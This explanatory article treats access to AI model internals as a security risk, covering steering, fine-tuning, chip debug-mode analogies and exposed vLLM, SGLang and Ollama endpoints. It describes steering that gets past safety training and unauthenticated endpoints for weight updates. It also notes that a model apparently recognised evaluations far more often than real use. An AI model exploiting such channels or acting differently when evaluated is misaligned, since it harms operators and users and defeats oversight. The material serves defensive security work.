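# Privileged access to AI model internals as a security risk

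## What a model's internals are and how people reach them

Privileged access to an AI model is any way of reading or changing the model beyond sending it inputs and receiving its ordinary outputs. Researchers at a developer use it when they record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A customer who retrains a hosted model on her own data has a narrow form of it, and an intruder can get it through a debugging address that an operator left open on a server. Engineers need most of these channels, but they can also let someone bypass a provider's safeguards. Filters on a chat service check the text that goes in and comes out, while safety training shapes the model itself. A person who can alter the model may be able to undo that training without sending a suspicious prompt.

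### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through this process. The model first converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" starts with the same list in a sentence about loans as in one about fishing. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so if "mud" and "fish" come before "bank", it shifts the list for "bank" towards the riverbank meaning. A feed-forward layer (or multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's list separately.

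Neither layer overwrites the list. Each adds something to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's list of numbers after block $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, $L$, the model rescales the list (the LN below, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

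$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these: −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so a service that returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would reveal nearly everything in the logits. After computing the probabilities, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

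Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, including the contents of $W_U$ and of the matrices inside every attention and feed-forward layer. They stay the same from one request to the next, and anyone who copies them has the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, including every $h_\ell$ above. They differ with each request and soon vanish. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists them among the evidence that exists only briefly and that operators rarely store. A person can steal weights from a disk, but to read activations she generally needs a running copy of the model or a server that saves them for her.

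Developers compute gradients to train a model. A loss function summarizes the model's errors as a single number, and the gradient measures, for each weight, how much that number would change if the weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Evaluators also compute gradients with respect to the input to find which change to a prompt would most affect the result.

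Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset after the main training has ended. A full fine-tune may change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. The model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, and training changes only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Adapters are small enough that a server can store several and apply a different one to each customer's requests.

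### Steering

Steering changes activations and leaves the weights alone. While the model processes an input, software adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In this formula, $h$ is the activation the model has computed, $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength and sign of the push, and $h'$ is the altered activation that the remaining layers receive. Real models use vectors of thousands of numbers, but for a three-number example, let $h = (0.5, -1.0, 2.0)$, $v = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$ and $\alpha = 2$. Then $\alpha v = (1.2, 0, -1.6)$ and $h' = (1.7, -1.0, 0.4)$. Setting $\alpha = -2$ reverses the push and gives $h' = (-0.7, -1.0, 3.6)$, while $\alpha = 0$ leaves $h$ unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used $\alpha = 0$ as its control. The researchers added $\alpha v$ at layer 40 at every token position and always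 took the top-scoring token, so they could attribute any difference between outputs to $\alpha$.

Researchers usually get $v$ by averaging a model's activations over each of two groups of examples that differ in one respect, such as terse and wordy answers, and subtracting one average from the other. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this kind of comparison to derive vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, then checked them by injecting them into a model and watching its behaviour shift.

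A list of numbers can have such an effect because models seem to represent many concepts as directions in their activation space. A well-known example is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz report that when Anthropic's researchers fixed this direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. (Fixing a direction's strength differs slightly from adding $\alpha v$, but both change the model's activations directly.) Anthropic briefly let the public chat with the steered model, but those users could only send it text, and only Anthropic could control the steering.

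Steering is less precise than the formula suggests. A layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so their directions overlap, and pushing along one can partly activate others. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a vector's effect also depends on the activations it is added to and on what the later layers compute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is about how unevenly these vectors work, but it also notes that people are drawn to them because they usually need less data than fine-tuning and take little compute to apply.

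### Reading, changing, and how long a change lasts

People with access to a model's internals can read them or change them. Reading log-probabilities, recorded activations or gradients may reveal the model's design or the text that other people are sending through it. This doesn't affect the model's answers, so users notice nothing. Steering the model, fine-tuning it or replacing its weights alters the answers. Security engineers would treat the first problem as one of confidentiality and the second as one of integrity, and the two call for different defences.

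*AI Steerability 360*, an open-source toolkit (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), sorts methods of controlling a model by whether they act on the prompt, the weights or architecture, the activations, or the step that picks output tokens. Changes also differ in how long they last. Adding a vector to the activations affects the model only while the software keeps adding it, which may be for a single request. A change to the weights affects every later request, whoever sends it.

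A hosted fine-tuning service limits the reach of such a change. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* documentation, a job creates a new model from the customer's dataset and returns the new model's name. The original is unchanged, so only requests that call the new name get the altered behaviour. An operator or intruder who instead swaps the weight file on a server changes the model for everyone who calls the existing name.

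A temporary change to a model can become a lasting one without altering its weight file. An operator can leave a steering vector switched on for all traffic, which changes every answer while the file stays identical to the approved one. Checking only that file would not detect the steering vector, or a LoRA adapter that a server loads alongside unmodified base weights.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

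Writers on AI evaluation borrow the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines them in the most detail of any recent work and bases its proposed access levels for evaluators on them. With black-box access, a person can query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the internals: log-probabilities and logits, some activations, control over how the software picks tokens, the results of the safety filters, and fine-tuning on the person's own data. White-box access gives full access to activations, gradients and logits, and lets the person change the model's internal states and fine-tune it with a loss function they choose.

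Charnock and colleagues took their basic definitions from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), but the two groups classify fine-tuning differently. Other definitions differ more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, as grey-box material, while Charnock and colleagues treat it as another output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations after an incident, describe the typical grey-box investigator as a company that deploys another firm's model and has logs and prompts but no access to the model's internals.

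| What a person can reach | Charnock and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Black | Not placed | Grey | Not placed |
| Logits or output probabilities | Grey | Grey | Grey | Not placed |
| Some activations | Grey | Grey | Not placed | White |
| Fine-tuning on own data | Grey | White | Not placed | Not placed |
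| Deployment details, such as logs | Separate category | Separate category | Grey | Grey |
| Training data | Separate category | Separate category | White | White |

An agreement that promises an outsider "grey-box access" therefore settles little until it lists the channels.

A deeper problem with using the three colours to measure risk is that they mix reading a model's internals with changing the model. Charnock and colleagues would give the same grey-box label to a fine-tuning customer, who can permanently change a model's behaviour without seeing any activations, and a researcher with read-only activations, who can see a great deal but change nothing. Their black-box level includes versions of the model without harmlessness training and the ability to switch off safety filters. Ordinary customers get neither, so both are privileged access in practice.

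Casper and colleagues define "de facto white-box" access as the ability to run any process on a model indirectly, without being able to copy its parameters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) makes this a separate level between grey-box and white-box access. The distinction matters for security because a provider can end this kind of access at any time but cannot recall a copy of the weights.

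### Why the channels exist

Researchers need to intervene on a model to find out how it works. If an activation rises whenever the text mentions a bridge, that shows only a correlation. Researchers can show that the model uses the activation by changing it and seeing the answer change.

Developers also read activations to debug models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates activations into readable text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English queries in other languages, and the method helped researchers find the training data responsible. They also used it in safety testing, where the translations suggested that the model recognized it was being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. A tester who saw only outputs would have had a hard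 time even suspecting this. The translations can be wrong, so Anthropic looks for support from other methods before relying on them.

Outside evaluators make a similar case for access. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs will expose a fault. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adds that vendors tend to train their models to do well on expected tests without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues compare black-box testing to judging a program without reading or modifying its source code.

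The commercial reason for access to a model's internals is customisation, and the market for it is shifting. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. According to the notice, as quoted in a customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can keep training until that date, and models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Microsoft offers hosted fine-tuning of several open models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

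Companies have seldom sold access to activations. The Decoder reported that Anthropic ran a research trial in which selected developers could strengthen some of Claude's internal concepts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched what it called the first hosted service for such work, and built it on open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that demand has been low because most simple uses of steering do no better than asking for the same thing in the prompt, and a large developer that wants different behaviour can train for it.

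### Hosted and open-weight models

All of these arrangements apply only when someone else holds the weights. The provider of a closed-weight or hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and decides which channels to open, for whom and for how long. Goedecke notes that only OpenAI can find or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them and has the hardware to run them has every channel described above. They can record any activation, compute gradients, steer the model, fine-tune it with any loss function, and switch off any filters that came with the software. The developer has no log of this and cannot stop it. The downloader still lacks information about how the developer made the model, such as the training data, unless the developer published that too.

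People can reach the internals of even very large open models. Goodfire modified an existing model server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, and applied its interpretability methods to the model in a single overnight run. On a smaller scale, Goedecke describes DwarfStar 4, a program with built-in steering that runs the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a user's own machine.

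Access control cannot protect an open-weight model from the people who download it, but it can protect the people who use a particular copy. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't need to hide the public weights, but it has good reason to control who can read the activations computed from patients' records and who can replace the model its doctors consult. Someone who rents the same model from a cloud company, like any customer of a hosted model, can reach that copy's internals only through channels that the host opens deliberately or leaves open by mistake.

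## How chip makers control debug and manufacturing modes

Chip makers faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Engineers need to inspect a processor's internal state and change what it is doing, but anyone else who gains the same access can often bypass the chip's other protections.

Engineers usually access a chip's internals through a JTAG port, named after the Joint Test Action Group. A chip keeps its working state in small stores called registers, and JTAG links many of these into a chain so that an engineer with a probe can read their contents one after another. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, reports that a debugger connected to an unrestricted port can halt the processor, run it one step at a time and access parts of its memory. Manufacturers use the port to find design faults, test chips on the production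 line and load firmware, the low-level software that starts a device. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (2022), a standard for controlling such ports, also lists extracting logs and recovering devices that no longer start among their uses. Nearly every product has a JTAG port for these reasons.

MITRE's *CWE-1191*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, covers chips that fail to check whether a person at the debug port has permission to use internal registers and test modes. MITRE gives the example of a home router with a login prompt and a strong password. Someone connected to an open debug port can stop the processor before the operating system starts, bypassing the password, and then copy the firmware or alter data. The weakness was on MITRE's list of the most important hardware weaknesses in 2021 and 2025.

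MITRE recommends that manufacturers disable the debug port, such as by blowing fuses inside the chip, or require users to prove their identity and permissions. The chip should also clear keys and other sensitive data from its registers when it enters debug mode. Some designers instead bury the port's pins in the middle layers of the circuit board, but a determined person can still wire into them, and MITRE doesn't accept secrecy as a sufficient defence. A badly designed password check is not much better. In one chip design from a 2021 hacking competition, the port allowed unlimited password guesses and checked only 32 bits of a 512-bit secret, which left about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all.

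### Intel's Manufacturing Mode on Apple laptops

Apple shipped laptops with Intel's Manufacturing Mode still switched on. The mode is part of Intel's Management Engine, a small separate computer inside the chipset that can reach almost all the data on the machine. Computer makers use the mode to test and configure their products, including setting the options for Boot Guard, which checks the startup software before the machine runs it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel ME's Undocumented Manufacturing Mode Suggests CPU Hacking Risks* explained that these options go into one-time fuses that burn only when the manufacturer closes the mode. If a manufacturer forgets to close it, an attacker could set the options instead.

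Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, found the problem (CVE-2018-4251) on MacBooks. An attacker with administrator rights could make the engine's part of the flash memory writable, install an older firmware version with known flaws, and take control of the engine even on a fully patched machine. The open mode thus let an attacker who controlled the operating system also take over a computer running underneath it, where the operating system's defences were unlikely to detect the attack.

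Apple (2018) described the impact more narrowly: a malicious application with root privileges might modify the flash memory that holds the startup firmware. It treated the flaw as a configuration error and corrected the configuration in macOS High Sierra 10.13.5, released on 1 June 2018. (Positive Technologies gives the fixed version as 10.13.4, which Apple lists as the affected one.)

Owners could hardly have fixed this themselves, because Intel had not publicly documented the mode or officially released the tools to close it. Tom's Hardware also reported that existing checking software couldn't detect it, though Positive Technologies published a tool that could. Positive Technologies found no such problem on the Lenovo Yoga and ThinkPad laptops it examined, so the problem came from how a manufacturer finished its machines.

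Intel's procedure for this is called End of Manufacturing. In a later white paper on the engine's security, Intel describes it as a mandatory command that writes the fuses, closes some debugging and manufacturing interfaces, and locks the access rules for flash memory. But a written requirement evidently wasn't enough. In February 2020 Intel was still urging manufacturers to complete the procedure, and from version 16 of the engine it split the command into three stages, after manufacturers asked for a more flexible process that would make steps harder to miss.

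### When the unlocking process is flawed

Intel's Delayed Authentication Mode was dangerous even when nobody had forgotten a step. Intel (2020) describes it in a white paper on two related vulnerabilities. In normal use, the management engine's debug interface stays closed. A computer maker can unlock the parts of the chipset it is allowed to customise, and Intel can unlock everything, but each needs a signed token that works on only one chip. The hardware erases a component's secrets before opening its debug interface, so even authorised staff never see them.

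Delayed Authentication Mode erased the keys in preparation for debugging but left the interfaces closed. Perhaps because of that, switching it on required the user's consent but no signed token, and someone with physical access to the machine could supply that consent.

The engine kept running in this state, however, and still needed keys to protect its firmware and data. It derived them from a blank value and a constant stored in the chip, so they were identical on every machine with the same generation of chip. Someone who extracted the constant through another vulnerability could work out the keys once and reuse them on all those machines. An attacker with physical access could then load their own firmware.

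Erasing the original keys kept them secret and protected data that the engine had encrypted before the switch. Intel's mistake was letting the engine keep trusting the replacement keys. Its fix derives those keys from a debug key unique to each chip, and some chips can also block older firmware that lacks the fix.

### From the factory to the repair bench

A chip needs different access at different points in its life, and designers can build those differences into the hardware. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, the documentation for an open-source security chip, gives an unusually complete account:

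| State | Purpose | Factory test functions | Debugging | Runs software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | New chip, before testing | No | No | No |
| Test, unlocked | Manufacturing tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test, locked | Protection in transit | No | No | No |
| Development | Writing software for the chip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Production | Normal use | No | No | Yes |
| Production end | Normal use, with repair access ruled out | No | No | Yes |
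| Return for repair | Diagnosis by the chip's maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrap | End of life | No | No | No |

An OpenTitan chip stores its manufacturing state in write-once memory, so a chip in production can never return to testing or development. Most of the earlier state changes require a secret token. Access closes for transport but reopens for more tests and again for repair. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a similar pattern for Caliptra, another security chip design. Debug access closes after initial testing and reopens for manufacturing, when the factory loads the secret that identifies the device. OpenTitan is stricter on this point and blocks the factory from loading certain root secrets while the chip is in a test state.

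Repair creates a conflict because the maker wants full access to a chip that now holds its owner's data. In OpenTitan's design, the maker needs a token unique to that chip to start a repair, and the hardware erases the owner's stored data before the repair state begins. The chip also derives its keys partly from its current state, so a chip under repair cannot recreate the keys it had in normal use. This stops the maker from using the repair process to impersonate the owner. A chip that enters the repair state never returns to service. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* describes a less drastic procedure for the company's own chips. It erases the main memory and confirms that it is empty before opening the debug port, but keeps one section of user data.

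OpenTitan does not support temporary debugging of production chips. Its designers say a safe version would have to expire after a set time and number of restarts, and each unlock would need a fresh signed exchange so that no one could replay an old one. Even then, an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

Arm's standard does allow debugging in the field. The device sends a one-time challenge, and the engineer's computer returns a signed token with a chain of certificates leading back to an authority that the device already trusts. Each certificate can limit access to one life-cycle state, one family of chips or a single chip. It can also limit what the engineer may do, through a row of bits in which 1 means allowed and 0 means denied. The device combines them like this:

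$$P_{\text{eff}} = (P_{\text{req}} \wedge P_{\text{mask}} \wedge S_{\text{mask}}) \vee (S_{\text{value}} \wedge \neg S_{\text{mask}})$$

Here $P_{\text{req}}$ is what the engineer requests, $P_{\text{mask}}$ is what every certificate in the chain allows, and $S_{\text{mask}}$ marks the permissions that the request and certificates can determine. $S_{\text{value}}$ gives the chip's fixed values for the rest. Suppose the four bits stand for reading logs, tracing, reading memory and writing memory. An engineer requests all four (1111), her certificates allow the first two (1100), and the chip permanently denies tracing ($S_{\text{mask}}$ = 1011, $S_{\text{value}}$ = 0000). The result is 1000, so she can only read the logs. A full power-off should lock a secured device again, though a lighter restart may keep the session open so that she doesn't have to authenticate again.

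### Applying the rules to models

These designs differ in detail, but together they suggest six rules for a maintenance mode:

1. It is off by default.
2. Users must authenticate, and they get only the permissions they hold.
3. Access expires without anyone having to remember to end it.
4. Other people can tell when it is on.
5. The device clears its secrets before access begins.
6. The manufacturer closes it before shipping.

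No published work seems to compare access to a model's internals with a chip's maintenance modes, so the rules for chips may not carry over. The nearest comparison is *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which borrows from the Linux operating system. Linux has fixed points at which a security module can approve or refuse an operation. The paper adds similar checkpoints to a model server, which use the model's activations to decide whether to release an answer. These checkpoints defend against users who send harmful prompts, but the design assumes that the operator and the server are trustworthy. Much of the risk from privileged access arises when that assumption is false. *No More, No Less* (2026) borrows the rule of least privilege and proposes limiting which internal computations a model can run for each request. That would restrict what a user can get from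 the model, but not who may inspect or alter it.

The first two rules fit models well. A model server can keep its debugging functions off unless an operator enables them, as the popular open-source server vLLM does with its development mode. An operator could also use separate permissions, like Arm's permission bits, for log-probabilities, activations, steering and fine-tuning. The server has to check these permissions on each request as well as at each login. With *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for reading and steering models on vLLM, the operator configures a steering vector and its strength, but an individual request can override both.

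Making access expire is much easier than undoing its effects. An operator can cancel an engineer's credentials after an hour, but any activations she saved and any model she fine-tuned will still exist. Similarly, malicious firmware on a chip can survive a restart. Restarting a model server may not even end the access, because the server could reload the same debug settings.

Chip designers implement the fourth rule with attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its state for another computer to check. Slides on Caliptra from the Hot Chips (2023) conference list both attestation and debug-mode status among the functions of a trusted chip. An equivalent report for a model would have to list any active steering vectors and adapters as well as the weight file. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's servers, uses attestation so that users' devices can check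 the server software.

Erasing secrets before debugging is only a partial solution for model servers. Engineers can still debug a chip after it erases its keys, but the most valuable secret in a model server is usually the weights, and engineers cannot debug the model without them. An operator can still keep customers' data out of the session by giving engineers a separate copy of the model with artificial prompts.

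The last rule needs the most adjustment for AI models. A hosted model stays under its developer's control, and the developer keeps changing it while people use it. Developers could close debugging channels at each release, but a software setting is easier to reverse than a blown fuse. Releasing an open-weight model opens every channel to anyone who downloads it.

### Where the comparison fails

Arm's standard assumes that a person needs physical access to the device, while a model's internals may be reachable over a network from anywhere. A model server also handles many customers' requests in the same batch, which allows mistakes that have no real parallel on a chip with one owner. When Zhang and colleagues tested their system without keeping its safety state tied to each request, ordinary batching released 878 answers that the same policy otherwise refused to give. The prompts came from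 HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

The effects of model access are also statistical. A halt command stops a processor, whereas a steering vector makes some answers more likely, and how well it works depends on the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found steering powerful for changing a model's mood but unreliable for controlling facts or identity, although simple changes to activations were enough to get past safety training. Defences built on activations also make errors. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 39.4% to 3.3% but raised wrongful refusals on a separate test from 0.8% to 3.1%. A tester can confirm that a debug port is closed by trying it, but has to run many prompts to estimate how much harm a steering channel allows.

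The most serious difference is that nobody can secure weights again once they have been copied. When attackers compromise the Management Engine's keys, Intel can revoke those keys and issue new ones through an update, and film streaming services can refuse machines that haven't installed it. A model developer can similarly cut off a customer's access, but it can't update a copy of the weights unless the holder chooses to install the update.

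## Finding debugging and management endpoints left open

An operator needs to list every channel to a running model before deciding who may read or change the model. Many of these channels are in a single program, because the server that answers customers' prompts often also has the controls engineers use to measure the server, pause it and replace its model.

### Why engineers' controls sit beside the public ones

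An inference server loads a model's weights onto graphics processors, accepts requests over a network and sends back the tokens the model produces. vLLM, SGLang, Ollama and llama.cpp are popular open-source examples. Clients reach each of the server's functions at a separate address, called an endpoint. In vLLM, they send chat messages to `/v1/chat/completions` and use `/health` to check whether the server is working.

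Engineers have good reasons to add other endpoints. Profiling endpoints record where the server spends its time. Weight-update endpoints help with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly generates answers and developers adjust its weights based on how those answers score. These endpoints let developers send the new weights to a running server without restarting it each round. Adapter endpoints load a customer's LoRA add-on without interrupting other users.

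The risk from these endpoints depends on who can call them. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which developers assume their software will run on a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but its documented setup for several users opens it to every network that machine is on. Ray, which spreads computing work across machines, has a dashboard with no authentication by design, because its developers expect a firewall in front of it.

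### What vLLM's API key leaves open

vLLM's *Security* documentation lists the server's endpoints one by one. This is a selection:

| Endpoint | Function | Type | API key protects it | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Answers chat messages | Ordinary use | Yes | Yes |
| `/invocations` | Runs the model through another address | Ordinary use | No | Yes |
| `/version` | Reports the software version | Read | No | Yes |
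| `/tokenizer_info` | Reports chat templates and tokenizer settings | Read | No | No |
| `/server_info` | Reports the detailed configuration | Read | No | No (development mode) |
| `/start_profile` | Starts a performance recording | Read | No | No |
| `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Loads an adapter | Change | Yes | No |
| `/update_weights` | Updates the model's weights | Change | No | Yes, if the model generates text |
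| `/pause` | Stops generation | Interrupt | No | Yes, if the model generates text |
| `/sleep` | Puts the engine to sleep | Interrupt | No | No (development mode) |
| `/collective_rpc` | Calls arbitrary methods on the engine | All three | No | No (development mode) |

When an operator sets a key with `--api-key`, a vLLM server checks it only on requests whose path begins with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`, so most management endpoints don't require it. Anyone who can reach the port can still pause the model and, according to vLLM's developers, update its weights. They can also use the model without the key through `/invocations`, which leads to the same functions as the protected paths. An operator who tests the key by sending a chat request without it could reasonably conclude that the server is locked, because it will refuse that request.

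The key also does not separate customers from administrators, because sending a prompt and loading an adapter require the same key. If the operator has enabled adapter loading on a running server, a customer with the key could change the model's behaviour. The developers advise operators to use a proxy or network controls to restrict the two adapter endpoints to trusted administrators.

vLLM's closest equivalent to a chip's maintenance mode is its development mode. Setting one environment variable adds eight endpoints, none of which needs a key. Most report settings, clear caches or put the engine to sleep, but the developers call `/collective_rpc` "extremely dangerous". Development mode breaks the rule that a maintenance mode must require authentication, and it has no documented time limit after which it switches off.

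### Making the inventory

An inventory that covered only these addresses would miss several ways in. The vLLM documentation suggests a wider search, which can run from the network inwards:

1. List every port on which the machine accepts connections. vLLM has an optional second interface, gRPC, with no authentication or encryption. A caller there can run the model, pause it or start weight updates that the operator has configured. PyTorch's library for distributed computing, which vLLM can use even on a single machine, also opens a port on all network interfaces by default.
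2. List the addresses the server answers after it starts. Plug-ins can add endpoints, including ones that silently replace a standard endpoint, and vLLM does not yet block such conflicts. Plug-ins such as vLLM Hook add functions that a standard list would miss.
3. Record the start-up options and environment variables that enable development mode, profiling and adapter loading.
4. Find out who can write to the folders that hold weights, adapters and cached files. vLLM loads its cached files without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can run code.
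5. List who can submit work to the other machines that run the model. On a Ray cluster, permission to submit work amounts to permission to run code on every machine. vLLM also copies most of the main process's environment variables to the others, and these may include passwords and access tokens.

For each endpoint, the operator notes whether it reads, changes or interrupts the model, who can reach it, what credential it needs and whether anyone still uses it. An endpoint with no current user is a candidate for removal.

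She has to repeat this after every upgrade. An older edition of the vLLM documentation listed three operational controls, all "always enabled". The current one lists nine, including the weight-update endpoint. An edition shortly before the current one contradicted itself by listing `/inference/v1/generate` as a protected endpoint and also as a way to bypass the key. She would have had to test the running server to find out which was true.

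Extra ports deserve particular attention because they may have their own flaws. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a flaw in an optional llama.cpp component that spreads a model over several machines. An attacker with no credentials could crash an exposed server or run code on it. The developers released a fix on 24 November 2026, two days before the flaw became public.

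### Six vulnerabilities in SGLang

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published an advisory on six vulnerabilities in SGLang. An attacker can exploit most of them without authentication. Three let an attacker run code on the server, one through adapter loading, one through weight loading and one through an optional debugging component called the dumper.

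The other three flaws expose information. On a server with no API keys, a remote attacker could extract all the model's weights. On a server where the operator has set only the administrator's key, a status endpoint reveals API keys. The last flaw, in the ordinary chat endpoint, could let an attacker read local files and reach internal services. The other five flaws are in management or debugging functions that a customer who only sends prompts never needs.

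CERT/CC recommended keeping SGLang off untrusted networks, dividing the network so that outsiders cannot reach the vulnerable endpoints, and disabling unused endpoints. It also advised operators to switch off a data format that SGLang's processes still used by default to communicate, because data in that format can carry code.

When the advisory came out, no patches existed and CERT/CC had failed to coordinate with the maintainers, although the maintainers had begun replacing the unsafe format. At least one affected component was still vulnerable months later. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), a vulnerability record dated 16 October, lists a code-execution flaw in the dumper in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 and names no fixed version. It rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10, but only servers whose operators have enabled the dumper's network port are at risk. CERT/CC has not revised its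 advisory since the day it appeared, so it doesn't show whether the maintainers have fixed the other five.

The July advisory followed two similar ones from CERT/CC. *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) came out on 18 May, and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) on 16 July. Neither had a patch or a response from the maintainers at publication. The three advisories came out within about ten weeks and cover ten vulnerabilities. An operator who relied only on patches would have been unprotected for at least part of that time, so network restrictions matter more.

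### Counting exposed servers

Estimates of how many model servers strangers can reach vary widely with the method. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected machines, on 20 April 2025. They looked for the usual ports, page titles and response headers of 15 tools and found 320,102 services. Ollama accounted for 155,423 and vLLM for 6,077, but the total also included tools such as Jupyter Notebook, which programmers use to write and run code.

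They then sent requests without credentials to a sample of each tool's services. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 responded (80%), but only 10 of 362 vLLM services did (2.8%), so exposed servers are not always unprotected. At that rate, about 170 of the 6,077 vLLM servers would be open, with a range of roughly 90 to 300 from sampling error alone. The study does not report whether vLLM's operational controls, such as pausing, were open on the servers that refused.

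Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, measured exposure directly by probing the whole IPv4 address space on Ollama's default port every day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026, except for three days when collection failed. They counted an address only if it returned a valid Ollama reply. The daily count started at 10,473, peaked at 16,821 on 25 April 2025 and ended at 16,059. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day each.

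The peak came five days after Hou and colleagues' search but was only about a ninth of their Ollama count. Old entries in the index can't explain the whole gap, because most of the sampled services responded. Some of it may come from listing the same machine under many names, because Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain that ran from two IP addresses. The daily probes can undercount, because they miss servers on other ports or on IPv6. They are still the better guide to how many Ollama servers are open on the default port at any one time, though they would also count a convincing decoy.

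Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can run its models and also download, create, copy and delete models, so a stranger could replace the model that its users rely on. Operators rarely upgrade vulnerable servers. For each of five known vulnerabilities, Xu and colleagues identified the addresses running a version without the fix and found that between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of vulnerable servers still fell for most of the flaws, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software.

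### From exposure to abuse

Finding an open endpoint shows only that somebody could misuse it. To look for actual attempts, researchers use honeypots, decoy servers that have no legitimate users. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports on four decoy Ollama servers that recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days from June to September 2026. About 79% of the interactions were only requests for the server's list of models or software version. Some of that traffic comes from research scanners and search engines that index the internet.

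Another 3,983 requests, or 1.4%, tried to download, upload, create or delete models. Downloads made up 3,832 of those and came from only 45 addresses. Many of the model names looked like tests of whether the server would accept a change. A few requests were more hostile. Of these, 29 tried to create a model under the name of an existing one, and others tried to install cryptocurrency mining software. The decoys held no real models, so Elzer and colleagues could not measure how often such attempts succeed on real servers.

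Hammouchi and Lenzini saw a similar mix over eight weeks from May to July 2026. Their decoy imitated several kinds of AI service, and 71% of the 2,342 addresses that contacted it sent only one request. But three sources sent 601 requests carrying code written to steal passwords and access keys. The code did not run because the decoy never executes what it receives. These requests show that someone is trying this attack, but one decoy and three sources are too few to estimate how common it is.

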